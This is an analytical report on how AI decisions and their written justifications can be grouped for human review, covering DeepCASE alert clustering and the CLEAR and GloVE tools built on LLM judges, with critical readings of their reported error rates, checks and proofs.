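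More recent work gives every image in a SpRAy cluster the same label, much as a reviewer of grouped cases would. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting models that rely on accidental clues. Most of these methods require labels showing which images contain the clue, so Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex and when one kind of image was very rare, which matters for grouped review because rare cases are often the ones a reviewer most wants to find.

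### How DeepCASE forms its groups

Security teams have for years received more alerts than they can review. *DeepCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 Cisco survey in which 41% of 3,540 organisations received more than 10,000 alerts a day. Staff investigated only about half of the alerts, and about a quarter of those investigated were real attacks.

Each case in DeepCASE is a security event and its context, up to ten events on the same machine during the previous day. The context matters because the same event can be harmless or dangerous. For example, a program that contacts an outside server at regular intervals (beaconing) may be checking for updates or waiting for an attacker's instructions.

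A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, takes in the context and gives each earlier event an attention weight. The weights add up to 1. The network is then trained to predict the latest event from the weighted context. That event has already happened, so the prediction itself has no use, but the training teaches the network to put weight on informative events.

The software adds up the weights for each type of event. In one example from the paper, three beaconing events had weights of 0.26, 0.33 and 0.38, and the other seven events in the context had about 0.005 each. The justification for that case is a list with 0.97 for beaconing and almost zero for every other event type.

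DeepCASE uses the weights only if the network gives the actual event a probability of at least 0.2. If the probability is lower, the software looks for weights that would have made the actual event more probable, then checks again. This raised the share of events that passed from 86% to 92%. The adjusted weights do not describe how the network made its original prediction, because the software found them by using the actual event. Even the original weights concern only why an event was predictable, and the analyst decides later whether it was dangerous.

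To compare two cases, DeepCASE adds up the differences between their lists:

d(**x**, **y**) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

DeepCASE treats two cases as neighbours if the distance between them is at most 0.1, the distance produced by moving 5% of the weight from one type of event to another. The clustering method DBSCAN starts a group where at least five cases lie close together, then adds their neighbours, the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. Nobody has to choose the number of groups beforehand, and isolated cases stay ungrouped. But because groups grow from neighbour to neighbour, cases at opposite ends of a group may differ by far more than 0.1.

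For example, DeepCASE divided 4,600 events of one type into 19 groups. In each event, a program had identified itself to a website in an unusual way. In one harmless group, an average of 48% of the weight fell on empty places in the context, where no earlier event had occurred. In a malicious group, an average of 44% fell on signs of an unknown program for mining cryptocurrency. An analyst can use these averages to summarise each group.

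### What the analyst still has to read

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events collected from 20 organisations over five months. Security staff had confirmed 45,100 of the events as parts of attacks. The data came from the security company Lastline, where three of the paper's authors worked.

The first month simulated an analyst starting from nothing, who reads ten cases from each group and every case that fits no group:

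| First month | Events | Events read |
|---|---|---|
| In 1,642 groups | 1,881,000 | 16,420 |
| In no group | 110,900 | 110,900 |
| Total | 1,992,000 | 127,300 |

Coverage, the share of events in groups, was 94.46%, and the amount of reading fell by 93.64%. Exemplars made up only about an eighth of the remaining reading. Reading 20 exemplars from each group instead of ten would still reduce the reading by almost 93%, so there is little reason to read fewer exemplars here.

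The saving depends much more on groups that mix risk levels. Van Ede and colleagues used five levels: informational, low, medium, high and attack. Of the 1,642 groups, 238 contained more than one level, and these held 619,800 events, about a third of all grouped events. Van Ede and colleagues recommend inspecting a whole group if the sampled cases differ in risk level, but the 93.64% saving counts only ten events read per group. If analysts detected all 238 mixed groups and read them in full, they would read about 745,000 events in total, and the saving would drop to about 63%.

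Van Ede and colleagues calculate that labelling a group by the riskiest of ten exemplars handles a mixed group correctly about 85% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 95 exemplars, and reaching 99% takes 262. They also give an overall figure of 97.76%, but this average includes the 1,404 uniform groups, where one exemplar is enough. It also counts groups rather than events, although mixed groups were on average nearly three times as large as uniform ones. Much of the mixing was mild. Groups with a single risk level or two neighbouring levels contained 98.56% of the grouped events.

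Group sizes ranged from five events to 583,900, which was 29% of the month's total. One wrong ruling on the largest group would do more damage than wrong rulings on hundreds of small ones. Reading ten exemplars from every group does not account for this difference, so a review team could reasonably read many more from the biggest groups.

### How often DeepCASE underestimated the risk

After the first month, DeepCASE matched 86.72% of about 7.0 million new events to known groups and labelled them automatically. Some of the rest formed new groups, and the simulated analyst again read ten cases from each, while 8.73% of all the events fitted no group. Altogether, the analyst had 90.53% less to read.

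That figure excludes any human time spent on automatic labels, although somebody has to respond to the alarming ones. DeepCASE labelled about 164,000 events as high risk or attack, but only 16,320 of them (about 10%) belonged to those two levels. If analysts opened all 164,000 individually, the saving would be about 88%.

Van Ede and colleagues report that DeepCASE underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Their results table shows 47 underestimates among 6.1 million automatic labels. But 5.4 million of those events were informational, the lowest level, so DeepCASE could not have underestimated them. The rates look different when calculated separately for each level:

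| True risk level | Automatic labels | Labels too low | Share too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 5,400,782 | Impossible | n/a |
| Low | 663,635 | 3 | 0.0005% |
| Medium | 18,640 | 32 | 0.17% |
| High | 3,446 | 4 | 0.12% |
| Attack | 12,878 | 8 | 0.06% |

DeepCASE underestimated the risk of about one in 800 events of medium risk or above. This rate is low, but it is more than 150 times the overall rate. DeepCASE labelled the eight underestimated attack events high risk, so an analyst would probably have seen them. The 32 underestimated medium-risk events were more worrying, because DeepCASE labelled them informational and analysts would have ignored them.

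One of the underestimated events was the first sign of a known backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access, so the neural network had no earlier events to weigh. Van Ede and colleagues found that in every attack where DeepCASE had dismissed a step as informational, it had labelled at least one other step as an attack. Network attacks usually leave several traces, so an analyst can still catch an attack after one step is dismissed. A wrongly refused expense claim may produce only one case, which would leave the reviewer no second chance to catch the error.

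DeepCASE achieved its low rate of underestimates partly by overestimating. It rated 520,000 events too high, about 11,000 for every event it rated too low. This may be a good trade-off for a security team.

Throttling, a much simpler method used in many security products, combines repeated alerts of the same type into one. In the same test, throttling over a whole day cut the reading by 87.83%, almost as much as DeepCASE, but it underestimated the risk of 1.34% of events. DeepCASE's main advantage over throttling was therefore that it underestimated risk less often. Without the neural network, DeepCASE's clustering labelled 80.59% of events automatically, compared with 86.72% with it, and underestimated the risk of about 0.01%.

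All these error rates depend on the stored labels being right. A filtering system selected 2.7 million of the 10.5 million events as likely parts of attacks, and security staff confirmed that 45,100 of those were. An attack that both missed would be labelled harmless, and DeepCASE would be counted as correct for dismissing it. One of the 20 organisations also supplied 68% of the events and 82% of the attack events, so the results may be weak evidence about the smaller ones.

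### Returning unclear cases to the analyst

Low confidence was the most common reason for DeepCASE to return a case to the analyst. In the Lastline tests, it accounted for 96% of the ungrouped events in the first month and 98% later on. This confidence measures how well the context predicts the event, not how certain the risk level is, so a predictable event can receive a wrong label without being returned to the analyst.

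The analyst's verdicts on returned cases can reduce later reading if they are used to create new groups. Without updates, DeepCASE covered 87.38% of the later events. Monthly updates raised this to 93.29%, and daily updates only a little further, to 94.23%. The improvement came from the added groups, while the network in some cases became less confident as it learned new events. Accuracy on covered events fell slightly, from 92.75% without updates to 92.16% with monthly updates and 91.39% with daily ones.

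An attacker could try to disguise an event by surrounding it with others. Van Ede and colleagues simulated this by replacing parts of the context with random events:

| Context events replaced | Cases returned to the analyst | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20% | 96.4% |
| 5 of 10 | 36% | 98.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 98% | 96.0% |

Random tampering mostly gave analysts more to read, which is safer than letting attacks through, at least until the analysts are overwhelmed. An attacker who knows the groups could do better by copying the context of a harmless group. Van Ede and colleagues found that this was possible for 6.32% of groups.

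### When attacks are one alert in 40,000

Teuwen and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology tested DeepCASE on data with a much smaller share of attack alerts. They used 24.5 million alerts raised over about five weeks on an educational institution's network. No security incident occurred in that time, so they added traffic from ten recorded attacks, which triggered 616 alerts. About one alert in 40,000 belonged to an attack, compared with one in 230 in the Lastline data. The definitions of an attack also differed, since the Eindhoven team counted only successful attacks and Lastline's labels may have included failed ones.

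Security teams often reduce false alarms by switching off detection rules that produce too many, which is called tuning. Teuwen and colleagues imitated this with two versions of a filter the institution's security team had used, then with a stricter filter. They left the attacks in the data and ran DeepCASE five times for each filter. In the table, alerts "sent to the analyst" include those DeepCASE returned as unclear and those it labelled as attacks.

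| Filter | Harmless alerts in the test | Harmless alerts sent to the analyst | Attack alerts sent to the analyst | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 million | 104,316 | 612 | 3 |
| Light | 3.4 million | 192,843 | 609 | 7 |
| Moderate | 217,672 | 23,912 | 615 | 0 |
| Strict | 78,098 | 11,703 | 615 | 0 |

Without a filter, DeepCASE dismissed only three attack alerts, but it correctly labelled only two and returned the other 610 as unclear. Grouping removed harmless alerts, while returning unclear cases to the analyst kept nearly all the attack alerts from being dismissed. The analyst would then have to find the 612 attack alerts among 104,316 harmless ones, with 170 false alerts for every real one. With the strict filter, DeepCASE correctly labelled 441 attack alerts, and there were 19 false alerts for every real one.

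Imbalance can damage this kind of grouping in several ways. Teuwen and colleagues point out that frequent alerts can push relevant ones out of the limited context, so the network never weighs them. Attacks may also be too rare to form a group, since the best settings on the unfiltered data required at least 50 cases per group. But the minimum group size cannot be the whole explanation, because with the light filter it was five, and DeepCASE still returned 98% of the attack alerts.

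The best settings also made the groups much looser. Van Ede and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.1 between neighbours, while the Eindhoven settings allowed between 0.75 and 1. At a distance of 1, two neighbouring cases can differ in where half of their weight falls. A sample from such a group is a weaker guide to the unread cases, unless the differences don't affect the verdict.

Filtering changes the balance between attacks and harmless alerts, but it also leaves fewer alerts, fewer types of alert and a different mix of contexts. Teuwen and colleagues therefore built further datasets in which these properties varied separately, and compared their effects in a regression with 80 observations. The outcome was a score that rewarded sending attacks to the analyst and penalised sending harmless alerts. The coefficient for imbalance was −1.03, so an increase of one standard deviation in imbalance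 went with a fall of about one standard deviation in the score. The next largest coefficient, for the variety of contexts, was −0.04.

The regression could not fully separate the effect of imbalance between attacks and harmless alerts from that of imbalance among alert types, some of which are far more common than others. The two were so closely correlated that Teuwen and colleagues left the imbalance among alert types out of the model, so some of the −1.03 may be due to that imbalance. They remain confident that imbalance of one kind or the other has a significant effect.

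Tuning, the older method, cut the harmless alerts by 99.6% on its own, a figure that matches the strict filter. The DeepCASE neural network, used alone on the unfiltered data, kept a similar share, 99.5%, away from the analyst, not counting any exemplars read to label the groups. Together, the two methods left 11,703 of the original 19.4 million harmless alerts.

Switching off a detection rule is a form of group ruling, because it removes every alert the rule would have raised, including any future alert caused by a real attack. The strict filter kept all the attack alerts in this test, but they came from only ten attacks. Other attacks might have triggered only the rules it switched off.

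The test was easier for DeepCASE than real use would be. All the attack alerts fell in the later part of the data, so DeepCASE would have had none to learn from. Teuwen and colleagues copied some of them into the training data, so DeepCASE was tested partly on alerts it had been trained on. They argue that the comparison between versions is still fair because this affected all of them equally. They do not present the results as a forecast of how DeepCASE would perform in practice.

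### Comparing the attention weights with an expert's

If the weights are to serve as justifications, they should at least point to events a specialist would consider relevant. Teuwen and colleagues asked an expert from the security team to rate how relevant each earlier event was to the attack alerts, then compared these ratings with DeepCASE's weights using cosine similarity. About a quarter of the pairs were identical, and about half had a similarity of at least 0.75. On the unfiltered data, though, roughly 30% had a similarity of 0.25 or less, which suggests that DeepCASE had emphasised the wrong events. Tuning brought its weights closer to the expert's ratings.

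A second expert independently rated 11% of the cases. The two experts agreed exactly on about 40% of these, but the similarity between their ratings was below 0.4 on about 20%. They agreed with each other about as well as DeepCASE agreed with the first expert, so Teuwen and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about whether DeepCASE's explanations are correct. The experts had most trouble when none of the earlier events seemed relevant, because they did not know how to assign the weight.

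To test the weights' faithfulness as well, somebody would have to change the highest-weighted events and see whether DeepCASE's output changed, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

### From stored alerts to working analysts

Neither DeepCASE study measured analysts working through a live queue of alerts. Van Ede and colleagues used stored labels in place of an analyst, so every sampled event received its label immediately. The 90.53% is a reduction in the number of events read, and the time saved could be quite different. Returned cases are unusual by design and may take longer than routine ones. If each took three times as long, the first-month saving would fall from about 94% to 82%.

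Real analysts also make mistakes, and grouping can extend a mistake from one alert to many. If an analyst misses the only dangerous exemplar in a sample, the whole group may be labelled harmless, and DeepCASE will go on dismissing similar events in later months. The simulation included the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but not the risk of an analyst misjudging the events in it.

An analyst's accuracy may also change once DeepCASE has removed the easy cases. The people who produced the stored labels reviewed a different mix of alerts, without a tool suggesting that certain events belonged together. An analyst who sees 170 false alarms for each real one could begin to dismiss returned cases by habit. But having far fewer alerts might also leave more time to examine each one.

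A trial could measure this by mixing recorded attacks into the alerts that analysts handle during normal shifts, as Teuwen and colleagues did with stored data. Half of the analysts would use DeepCASE and half would use their usual tools. The trial would measure how many hours each group worked and how many of the planted attacks it missed.

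## Grouping written justifications

Software can compare two lists of attention weights with simple arithmetic, but it needs a language model to group written reasons. The model shortens the reasons, matches them and names the groups, and it can make a mistake at each step. In 2025, IBM researchers published two tools for grouping reasons, both built on AI judges, which are language models that assess text. CLEAR groups a judge's criticisms of another system's answers, and GloVE groups the reasons for a judge's own verdicts.

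### From critiques to issues

CLEAR builds on key point analysis, which condenses many short opinions, such as product reviews, into a few main points and counts how many opinions match each one. Yehudai and colleagues describe a version that uses language models throughout:

1. An AI judge scores and critiques each answer, and a language model shortens the critique of any answer that got less than full marks.
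2. A language model reads up to 150 of the shortened critiques and lists the problems that recur.
3. A further prompt removes duplicates, leaving between three and 15 issues.
4. A language model matches each critique to one or more issues on the list.
5. The user picks an issue on a dashboard and opens the cases behind it, each with its question, answer and critique.

The matching in step 4 turns a list of critiques into groups that a reviewer can rule on. Shortening and matching take about two model calls per critique. If the judge found fault with 2,000 of the 10,000 expense refusals, these two steps would add about 4,000 calls to the judge's 10,000.

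The limit of 150 critiques in step 2 makes rare problems easy to miss. If ten of the 2,000 critiques mention an overlooked approval, a random sample of 150 would include none of them about 46% of the time, and a single mention would hardly look like a recurring problem. If the problem isn't on the list, step 4 can only put those ten critiques under a broader heading or leave them out.

### Answers with several faults

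In the paper's main example, GPT-4o judged an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, on its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the results, with shortened descriptions of the issues. The last column comes from a comparison of methods later in the paper.

| Issue | Share of answers, main example | Share of answers, method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None detected | 78.4% | 83.7% |
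| Calculation errors | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Misunderstood problem | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Overlooked or misread information | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Missing steps | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Logical errors | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Misapplied concepts | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Unnecessary complexity | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Wrong units | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Results not checked | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Out of every 1,000 answers in the main example, 132 had calculation errors and 118 showed a misunderstanding of the problem. These add up to 250, but only 216 answers had any issue, so at least 34 had both.

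Some of this overlap is real, since a model that misreads a question may also skip a step and reach the wrong total. Other issues overlap because they mean nearly the same thing. For Mixtral's answers to TechQA, a set of technical support questions, CLEAR listed "Omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3%) separately from "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%). The dashboard can select answers that have one issue but not another, so a reviewer can at least divide the cases into groups that don't overlap.

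Giving each case a single category would also remove the overlap, but the result can depend on which category the software tries first. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for three kinds of failure in twelve models' answers to mathematics problems. About half of the 1,546 wrong answers showed evidence of more than one kind. One category, "Compositional Collapse", covers cases where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. It accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of the failures, depending only on the order of the tests. It was the largest category under three of the six possible orders, so the order could change which category a reviewer sees first if they start with the largest group.

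### The same answers counted differently

The two columns of the CLEAR table give different shares of answers with calculation errors, 13.2% and 7.4%. The columns cover the same model and the same problems, and the paper words the nine issues identically in both. Yehudai and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from the critiques, the matching or both. When a Llama model instead of GPT-4o extracted and matched the issues, the share with calculation errors was 15.2%.

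The judge's instructions can matter even more. On TechQA, the judge found no issues in 51.9% of Mixtral's answers when given a general prompt, and in 18.5% when the prompt named criteria specific to the task.

The older form of key point analysis, which Yehudai and colleagues also tested, often takes its labels almost word for word from individual critiques. It put 11.2% of GSM8K answers under "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect." That label may fit the critique it came from, but it is unlikely that one answer in nine went wrong at step 7. A reviewer who trusted the label would be misled about most of the answers in the group.

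Yehudai and colleagues compare the issue lists by reading them and consider GPT-4o's the most accurate and specific. They also note that CLEAR found issues in 23.4% of the TechQA answers from Phi-4 and 48.1% of those from Mixtral, a weaker model. The only other test of the lists is a user questionnaire. The paper doesn't measure how many real problems the lists omit or how often a critique ends up under the wrong issue. GSM8K comes with correct answers, which could have been used to check the judges, but the judges worked without them.

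The categories may vary less between models than the proportion of critiques in each. *GRACE* (2026) derived eight categories of reasoning error from one model's critiques, then repeated the process with a model from another company. It found much the same categories, in different proportions. When software assigned each of the second model's critiques to the nearest original group, the average cosine similarity to the group's centre was 0.849. This is only modest evidence that the categories match, because two sentences with opposite meanings can have a higher similarity.

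An issue list also depends on what a judge tends to notice. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compared human and AI reviews of 300 conference papers. All three AI models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but they criticised missing comparisons with existing methods more often than human reviewers did, and how much computing a method needs less often. A conference organiser who grouped only the AI criticisms would therefore rank the issues differently from one who grouped the human criticisms.

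### Problems the judge never mentions

CLEAR's largest group on GSM8K was "No Issues Detected", and a busy reviewer would naturally skip it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) suggests that this is risky. An AI judge checked conversations from a customer-facing system that handled transactions, and caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed. It caught faults visible in a single reply, such as invented statistics, but missed those that required following the whole conversation, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's cart. An AI judge checking expense refusals might similarly miss an approval given in an earlier email.

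Suppose the judge criticises 2,000 of the 10,000 refusals, and these include 50 of the 200 wrong ones. Grouping could help the reviewer get through the 2,000 quickly, but even perfect grouping would miss the other 150 wrong refusals, which are among the 8,000 without a critique. The reviewer can check for missed errors by reading 160 of the 8,000 at random, which takes eight hours and has about a 95% chance of turning up at least one wrong refusal.

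### Checking that cases are in the right group

*Agentic CLEAR* (2026), a successor to CLEAR for AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, does compare its issues with human labels. The test used 117 recorded runs in which people had marked errors of reasoning and planning in 12 categories. The best judge, GPT-5, reached a micro-F1 of 0.497. F1 combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the real errors it finds):

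F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.497 would mean that about half the labels were right and that the tool found about half the errors. A second version of the score, which gives every category equal weight, was 0.459. The tool recovered most of the human categories, so it was better at listing issues than at labelling individual runs. A group ruling also needs the individual assignments to be right. The matching might not explain all of the low score, because the judge could have missed errors and the translation of issues into human categories could have added mistakes.

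Other researchers have relied on language models to check the groups. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models into 17 categories, giving each answer one label based on its first major error. They report that the categories covered 95.2% of the errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that 313 of 324 freely worded error labels fitted a fixed set of eight categories. High coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, though.

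To test accuracy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed a second model each sampled error with its assigned category and a random wrong one. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a random wrong category is usually easy to reject. For example, an answer that leaves out a required section obviously doesn't belong under "Unit Conversion Error". It might well belong under "Incomplete Reasoning", but with 16 wrong categories to draw from, the test includes that alternative only one time in 16.

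Groups can pass many such checks and still be poor. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) tested software that sorts customer feedback into categories and subcategories. The results passed every common check made by a language model. Yet three-quarters of the records were mixed across product areas that the categories were meant to keep apart, and every label at the lowest level repeated the labels above it word for word. The same faults appeared in all four runs, on two real collections of feedback.

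Human checks can reveal more. Beesetty asked native speakers of eleven languages to review 179 answers and compared their verdicts with Claude's using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.932 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.093 for whether a wrong answer was a case of Compositional Collapse. Of the 142 answers that the reviewers considered wrong, Claude put 94 in this category and the reviewers put 52, but only 38 answers were in both groups.

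A second set of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well (κ = 0.659), which suggests that the category is not too vague to use. When Beesetty then replaced Claude's original prompt with the reviewers' instructions, Claude's agreement with the second set of reviewers on the same answers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The wording of the instructions explained most of the gap. However, the reviewers and Claude had all seen the same example of the category, which may have led them to read it in the same narrow way.

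In other studies, people and models have agreed from the start. In *CritICL* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorted reasoning failures into categories, and its agreement with people on 100 examples was 0.74, close to the 0.80 between people. A review team can't assume either result for its own categories. The team could have two people and the model label the same sample with the same instructions, which would show whether any disagreement comes from the category or from the model.

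Beesetty's human reviewers also helped expose a group of mistaken criticisms with a shared cause. One problem asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations didn't say that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted, so the correct answer to the translated question was 11%, but the answer key said 89%. In 27 of 32 answers to the faulty versions, Claude criticised the model for noticing a detail and then dropping it, while the two sets of human reviewers did so in only four and eight. Grouping by critique would have put most of these cases together under a convincing summary, and a reviewer would have had to read the question itself to discover that the models had done nothing wrong.

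*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups the failures of language models and describes two tests of the groups that a review team could copy. In the first, people see several cases from one group and one from another, and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. In the second, they see representative cases beside the group's description and judge whether it fits. Using cases from the edge of the group would make the second test harder to pass, since representative cases are the most likely to fit.

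### Merging reasons into rules

CLEAR describes what is wrong with an answer. GloVE is designed to describe why a judge reached its verdicts. Gajcin and colleagues build it from the BECAUSE and DESPITE explanations introduced earlier, which could be useful for grouped review because the DESPITE part records what spoke against the decision. Here is how the method would apply to expense refusals:

1. A language model proposes short concepts for and against each refusal, and a language model keeps only those that LIME's important words support. The judge does not propose the concepts itself, because many judges can output only a label.
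2. The software draws a network with a point for each concept and an arrow from every BECAUSE concept to every DESPITE concept in the same explanation.
3. It finds concepts that have similar embeddings and support the same verdict. A language model proposes several labels for them.
4. A tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label. The label that the most concepts entail wins, and only concepts whose probability exceeds a threshold merge into it.
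5. The merged concept inherits their arrows. After several rounds of merging, the software reads off a rule for each remaining concept.

Suppose one refusal has the explanation "hotel over the limit DESPITE director's approval" and another has "taxi over the limit DESPITE no late trains". Both BECAUSE concepts entail "spending limit exceeded", so the explanations can merge into the rule "refuse IF spending limit exceeded DESPITE director's approval, no late trains". This rule no longer shows that the approval applied to the hotel bill and the lack of late trains to the taxi.

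Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging keeps every arrow, but the arrows alone don't show which reasons occurred together in one case. By their definition, a case matches such a rule if it contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts, so an ordinary over-limit claim with nothing in its favour would not match this rule.

The entailment check prevents labels that are false for their members, but it doesn't prevent vague ones. For example, "hotel over the limit" entails "problem with the claim", and so does every other reason for a refusal. Choosing the label that the most concepts entail therefore favours vague labels, unless the language model proposes only specific ones.

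### How often the rules match the judge

Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity for two judges of harmful text, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the judge give the same verdict. In the main results over seven datasets, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.97 for LlamaGuard. The comparison method, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words. GloVE matched or beat GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but GELPE had higher fidelity on five of the seven for LlamaGuard.

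Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without the entailment check:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, with check | Granite Guardian, without | LlamaGuard, with check | LlamaGuard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BeaverTails | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| HarmBench | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
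| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

They write that fidelity to Granite Guardian fell on all datasets without the check, but on HarmBench it rose from 0.93 to 1.00. For LlamaGuard, it fell sharply on two datasets, rose on two and hardly changed on three. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With the check, the same method scored 0.83 for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod in the main results but 0.74 in this comparison.

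The extreme scores probably reflect the datasets more than the rules. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so if the judge recognises them as harmful, rules that label everything harmful will score close to 1 and rules that label everything harmless will score close to 0. Neither set of rules would explain anything. Removing the check may have pushed the rules from one extreme to the other.

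Gajcin and colleagues also report F1 scores, which help to expose such rules. Without the check, fidelity to LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. If F1 measures success on the harmful prompts, as is usual, the rules matched almost none of LlamaGuard's "harmful" verdicts, and nearly all their agreement with it was on harmless prompts. GELPE has the same weakness on some datasets. On XSTest, its fidelity to LlamaGuard was slightly higher than GloVE's (0.63 against 0.60), but its F1 was much lower (0.08 against 0.66).

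Plain fidelity would be even less informative for expense refusals. If a team collects only refused claims, the rule "refuse everything" has a fidelity of 1, so the test needs to include approved claims as well.

### Whether the concepts can flip a verdict

Gajcin and colleagues write that their method checks that the concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the procedure they describe doesn't establish this. LIME runs the judge on altered versions of a text, which gives some evidence about individual words. Another model then links those words to concepts, for example "cut off" to "distressing imagery", and the procedure doesn't test that link. To show that a concept can flip the verdict, somebody would have to add it to a harmless text, or remove it from a harmful one, and run the judge again.

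*GIFT*, a method for explaining image classifiers, works in the opposite order. It first generates counterfactuals, which are altered images that the classifier labels differently. It then has a model describe the alterations in words and combines the descriptions. A description can still be wrong, but each one is based on a change that affected the classifier's output.

### Whether merged concepts still fit the original reasons

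Lemma 4.2 in the GloVE paper is supposed to guarantee a link between the merged concepts and the original ones. If t is the entailment threshold and the software has merged concepts for N rounds, the lemma states that every remaining concept c satisfies

P(c) > tᴺ × Σ P(original concept)

with the sum taken over all the original concepts. This cannot be true in general. Suppose there are two original concepts, each present in 80% of cases, and they merge in one round with a threshold of 0.9. The lemma then requires the merged concept to have a probability above 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, but no probability can exceed 1. The mistake is to add the probabilities of concepts that can occur in the same case.

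If FactReasoner's estimates are right, a weaker bound does hold. For any single original concept a that became part of c,

P(c) > tᴺ × P(a)

Even this bound ensures only that the merged concept is common enough, so a label as vague as "problem with the claim" would easily satisfy it.

Passing the check in each round doesn't guarantee that the final label fits the original reason, either. All penguins are birds and nearly all birds can fly, but no penguin can. In the same way, one round could merge "approved hotel bill over the limit" into "hotel bill over the limit", because the first entails the second. If 95% of hotel bills over the limit break the expense policy, the next round could merge that label into "breaks the expense policy" with a threshold of 0.9. Both merges pass the check, but the final label is false for every approved bill, and those are the cases the reviewer needs to find.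 Software could reduce the risk by checking each final label against the original reasons as well as the previous round's labels.

### Matching decisions with missing reasons

Fidelity measures only whether verdicts match, so a set of rules can reproduce every decision and still lose some of the reasons. Suppose 250 hotel bills are refused, all of them over the limit. The written reason for 240 of them is the limit, but the other ten were refused because the company had already paid them. The rule "refuse IF hotel over the limit" gives the right verdict on all 250, but the summary omits that ten were already paid. If the reviewer thinks the limit was too strict and overturns the whole group, the company pays those ten bills twice.

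Losing a DESPITE reason can be just as harmful. If the AI system wrongly refused ten bills that a director had approved, a rule that ignores approvals matches those ten decisions perfectly. The rule has high fidelity because it reproduces the system's mistakes, and the reviewer no longer sees the approvals that would have revealed them.

Calculating how much each reason counts would not solve this. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart use a language model to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then relate those concepts to the preferences with a regression that people can inspect. This method could show that approvals have little influence on refusals overall, but the reviewer would still need to know which refused claims had an approval.

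A team can test whether the rules preserve the reasons by taking 100 refusals at random and comparing all the BECAUSE and DESPITE reasons for each with the rule that covers it. At three minutes a case, this takes five hours. If every reason is recognisable in the rules for all 100, the team can be 95% confident that the rules lose a reason in no more than about 3% of cases.

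## What summaries leave out, and whether the justifications are true

Suppose an AI system refuses three hotel bills, and a language model summarises its reasons as "hotel bill over the nightly limit".

| Claim | Written reason | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A | £60 over the nightly limit, no approval | Uphold the refusal |
| B | £45 over the nightly limit, director's approval attached | Pay the claim |
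| C | £80 over the nightly limit, but the bill may cover two nights | Check the bill |

The summary omits the approval in B and the doubt in C. A reviewer who upholds the whole group wrongly refuses B and perhaps C. Other summaries could be worse. "Hotel bills over the limit without approval" is false about B, and "staff ignore the hotel limit" generalises from three bills to all staff.

Researchers have tested language models for all these faults, though mostly on medical, scientific and political texts. Finding out whether the system really refused the bills for the stated reasons takes a different kind of experiment.

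### Doubts that turn into facts

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether a model keeps phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when it summarises a patient's notes for another clinician. They used software to mark 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents and give each finding one of five levels of certainty. They then checked which findings were still in the summaries and whether their certainty had changed.

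| Model | Instruction | Findings kept | Kept findings with the same certainty | Kept findings turned into definite statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Preserve doubts | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preserve doubts | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
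| gpt-oss-120b | Preserve doubts | 59% | 56% | 29% |

With the plain instruction, fewer than one in four findings appeared in the summary with their original level of certainty. Telling the models to preserve doubts raised this share to between 33% and 42%.

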